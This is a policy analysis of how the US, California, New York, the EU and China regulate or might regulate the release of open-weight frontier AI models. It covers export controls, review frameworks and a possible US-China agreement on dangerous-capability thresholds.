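President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, must develop a classified test of hacking ability. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describe three voluntary steps for a developer:

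1. Ask the government whether a model in development would qualify.
2. Give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model.
3. Help the government choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licences for developing, publishing or distributing models, though Congress could still create them. Mondaq adds that a developer that refuses to take part may attract scrutiny and damage its reputation, so the review may be nearly compulsory in practice. A developer has little chance of challenging the government's decision because the evidence is classified.

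The White House settled the details in August but didn't publish them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. "State-of-the-art" has no clear definition. A month later, a source cited in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summed up the government's approach as telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one.

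The framework may not exclude open-weight models for long. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering adding them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The version described in August would not have covered Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December.

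The framework therefore reviews the models whose developers can still correct a mistake after release, and leaves out those whose developers can't.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and any part outside testers played in it.

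California's law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so it covers published weights. But it doesn't set a level of danger above which a release is prohibited. A developer that reports its tests honestly and follows its own framework can publish whatever the framework allows. The law's main effect is to make voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework rules out publishing weights above a certain threshold and the company does so anyway, California can penalise it by up to $1 million per violation.

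Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These reports will probably include less about downloaded models, because developers have no logs of how those models are used.

New York's RAISE Act will work similarly, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Both laws could face federal opposition, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

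### The European exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including as a download, wherever the developer is based. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, are exempt from the first two requirements.

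The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act's reasoning is that openness makes a model easier to understand but doesn't make it harmless. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because corrective measures are harder after release.

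For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens counts only the parameters that process each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion, so it would pass the European threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would need about 160 trillion to pass California's. A frontier-weight release can therefore fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

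The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement above a certain scale. Kimi K3's licence requires one from large hosting companies, so Moonshot probably couldn't use the exemption even if K3 posed no systemic risk.

### What Europe asks of a developer that can't monitor use

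The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin in case tests don't bring out the model's full abilities, safeguards fail or the model's abilities improve after testing. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean not releasing the model. This is the closest thing to a dangerous-capability threshold in the current rules, although the developer sets the level.

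The Code also requires safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and takes into account how the developer plans to release the model. No existing safeguard clearly meets that standard for a model that anyone can download, so an assessment of a very capable open-weight model would have to rely mainly on what the model can't do.

After release, developers must keep gathering evidence about the model's risks. Some of the Code's examples don't require access to users' conversations, such as reading public forums, searching software repositories and known malware for signs of the model, paying people who report flaws, and collecting users' complaints. A developer can do all this for published weights, but it will learn about popular modified versions more easily than about a criminal's private copy.

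People who modify a model often don't have the same duties as its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes an "uncensored" version usually won't have to test it under the Act, though they may break other laws.

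Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which could end official downloads, but no developer could fully recall published weights. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems and didn't include changes to the open-source exemption or the compute presumption.

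### Openness and control in China

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster argues that Xi was not endorsing open weights unconditionally, since Chinese law has long given development and security equal emphasis.

Some observers expect Beijing to stop open releases once models become useful to dissidents. Webster thinks this is less likely than a ban prompted by a cyber threat. People in China have to identify themselves to go online and use large platforms, and running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. The models also have some political censorship in their weights.

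Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them models to design for. They expect a three-level system: anyone could release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry's talks with AI companies have included the option of banning publication of the most advanced models. It warns that without reliable tests of dangerous abilities, officials may set the limit too high or too low.

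The first formal proposal came on 16 October. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) identifies it as Announcement No. 48, in which two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export catalogue. Companies could not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list and would need a licence to export those on its restricted list.

The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the prohibited list would include the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), that list would also include generating malicious code, while the restricted list would include discovering software vulnerabilities.

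The proposal treats hosted models and weights differently. AsiaOne reports that it covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The proposal is almost the reverse of the American framework, which reviews closed models and leaves out open ones.

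How much the proposal would restrict depends on how it defines restricted technology. Almost any model that is good at programming can find some vulnerabilities. Most strong Chinese open-weight models would need a licence if that ability alone were enough to make a model restricted, but few would if the rule covered only specialised hacking tools. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that the proposal targets general models.

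Companies had to register certain transfers from 16 October, before the rules were final. Open releases still continued. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and Tencent published Hy4's on 20 November.

### Why export controls have mostly missed published weights

American export law generally doesn't control technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended controls to the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's judgement that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks".

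The exemption could encourage developers to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule also covered weights trained abroad on American-controlled hardware, unless the developer released them openly. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign laboratory, but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

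The department controlled two models directly in June 2026. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the department told Anthropic on 12 June that foreigners, even those living in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only under a licence. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. By 9 July the government had removed the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

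The order worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies, which isn't true of a developer that has published its weights. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

A government can require developers to get a licence before they release weights, as China has proposed. A similar American rule might face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. That protection may not cover weights, since people can't read them as they read code.

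Governments can also control the chips that developers need for training. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers get around American controls by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November. Tighter controls could slow the next Chinese model, though they can't affect weights that are already public. They may also give Chinese companies, which are already short of chips, another reason to publish their weights.

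### The American debate about Chinese models

Kimi K3 revived several earlier proposals. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that its release compressed a year of unresolved debate into a single news cycle. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists the measures officials had considered:

- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
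- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively require American companies to get a licence before dealing with them;
- restricting Chinese models in supply chains;
- publishing official advice against using them.

Each measure would affect law-abiding companies much more than criminals. Hosting liability could still reduce some misuse, because people without ten specialised processors need a host to run the largest models. A host that might have to pay for a breach would have a reason to log requests and check its customers. An Entity List entry would put more pressure on the developer, but could also cut off American researchers who find flaws in its models.

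In August, Axios described the question as far from resolved. Khawam's article in late September still dealt with what controls could achieve. On 4 November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### One model in four countries

Suppose Moonshot, in Beijing, publishes a model on Hugging Face, an American website. A German hospital downloads it to summarise medical records, and a criminal group in a fourth country downloads it to attack hospitals.

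Only China can reliably prevent the release, because Moonshot's staff, offices and computers are there. The EU can require tests and a report, and a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. If Moonshot refuses, the European Commission can fine it, but may struggle to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. The American government's voluntary framework doesn't apply.

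After publication, the United States could order Hugging Face to remove the files, and Germany could restrict how the hospital uses them. Neither measure would stop the criminals, who could get a copy from a mirror or a torrent and run it on their own processors. They are already breaking the law, so a licence condition or a ban on business use would do little to deter them.

| Who has the duty | What a government could require | Who could escape it |
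|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | Worst-case tests, a public report, a licence or a delay | Developers in countries without the same rule |
| Download sites | Hosting only models with a safety report, removing dangerous ones quickly | People who use mirrors abroad or torrents |
| Companies that host models | Filters, logs, customer checks and liability for negligence | People who run their own copies |
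| Companies that rent out processors | Identity checks and investigation of reported abuse | People who own enough hardware or use a foreign supplier |
| Businesses that use models | Security tests, records and human supervision | People who ignore the law |

Only duties that apply before publication can keep a dangerous ability from reaching the public. Later duties are still worth having, though a rule on hosting would miss much of the use of small models.

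How much a rule achieves depends on which country acts. If an American rule had stopped the release of Amazon's Ergo in early December 2026, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already out and stronger overall. If China had stopped K3.1 Pro instead, Ergo would still have been available, and by Raschka's figures the best downloadable model would have been at most 84 days further behind the closed ones. These comparisons use general scores, so the results could differ for hacking or biology.

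A rule in one country can therefore delay the spread of an ability by weeks or months, which may be long enough to repair software, but it can't delay it for much longer if developers elsewhere are close behind. Such a rule works best when the country's open-weight developers have a clear lead over those elsewhere, as China's did in November.

### Countries that depend on other countries' models

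Restrictions in China or the United States would also affect other governments that build on Chinese or American models. The Sovereign AI Index, which Consensus Drift describes, lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside those two countries, covering computing, models and data.

In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri sees China's draft controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, with implications for foreign governments and companies. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of these models but isn't doing so, and that a cutoff might hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad more than Chinese companies.

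They would at least keep the models they already have, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that companies could download and run themselves. The day after that, the city of Rio de Janeiro released a model it had based on Alibaba's Qwen.

But countries that rely on downloaded models still need security fixes, hardware and newer versions. Lawfare compares Chinese open weights with the subsidised telephone network equipment that Chinese companies once supplied. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its network, with help from a second Chinese supplier.

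Governments can reduce this dependence by keeping verified copies of the models they use, testing replacements from several countries, and designing public services so that they can switch models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to study in detail how people use Chinese open-weight models before acting. These uses matter because a country that only translates forms with a model can wait for a replacement far more easily than a country whose hospitals depend on it.

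These countries have an interest in any review because they could lose useful models and be attacked with dangerous ones. Smaller countries could ask for early access to test results, or for time to protect their hospitals and power companies before the weights become public.

### What would the United States and China have to agree on?

AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. These are a start, and a message about a dangerous release would help defenders, but a joint rule would have to apply before the release.

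The two countries would first need to agree which models to cover. A rule based on compute or general rankings could miss a small model specialised in one dangerous task. A better rule would name specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a complete attack on a defended network, and require both countries to test models for them with refusals removed. The threshold would have to stay fixed; otherwise each country's releases would loosen the rule for the other.

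Each government would have to trust the other's tests, because neither is likely to hand over its companies' unreleased weights, and Washington wants to keep its hacking tests classified. Each could test its own developers' models and share the methods and a summary of the results. They could calibrate their tests on older models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.2. Both would then be testing the same model, so any difference in scores would come from the testing.

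An agreement would also need to settle what happens after a bad result. The governments could require the developer to withhold the weights, remove the dangerous ability and test again, or offer the model only as a hosted service. Reviews would need a deadline so that neither government could use an endless review to hold back the other's companies.

The part of the agreement that covers public releases would be easy to verify, because other people would notice published weights even if the laboratory had trained the model in secret. Both governments would soon know about a violation, but neither could reverse it. The penalty would therefore have to be severe enough to deter a release, for example the loss of access to chips or to the other country's cloud companies.

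China would probably give up more than the United States under a shared rule, because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies earn their money from closed ones. China might therefore want easier access to chips in return, and the United States might demand limits on distillation. Linking the rule to these disputes could make an agreement worth signing for both countries, but would also make it much harder to reach.

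The agreement would eventually have to include other countries. Developers in France, Canada and elsewhere also publish weights, and a company could move its release to a country outside the agreement. The two governments could discourage this by applying the same conditions to anyone who trains on their chips or uses their cloud services. That would cover most frontier developers today but be less effective for a small model trained on a few hundred older processors.
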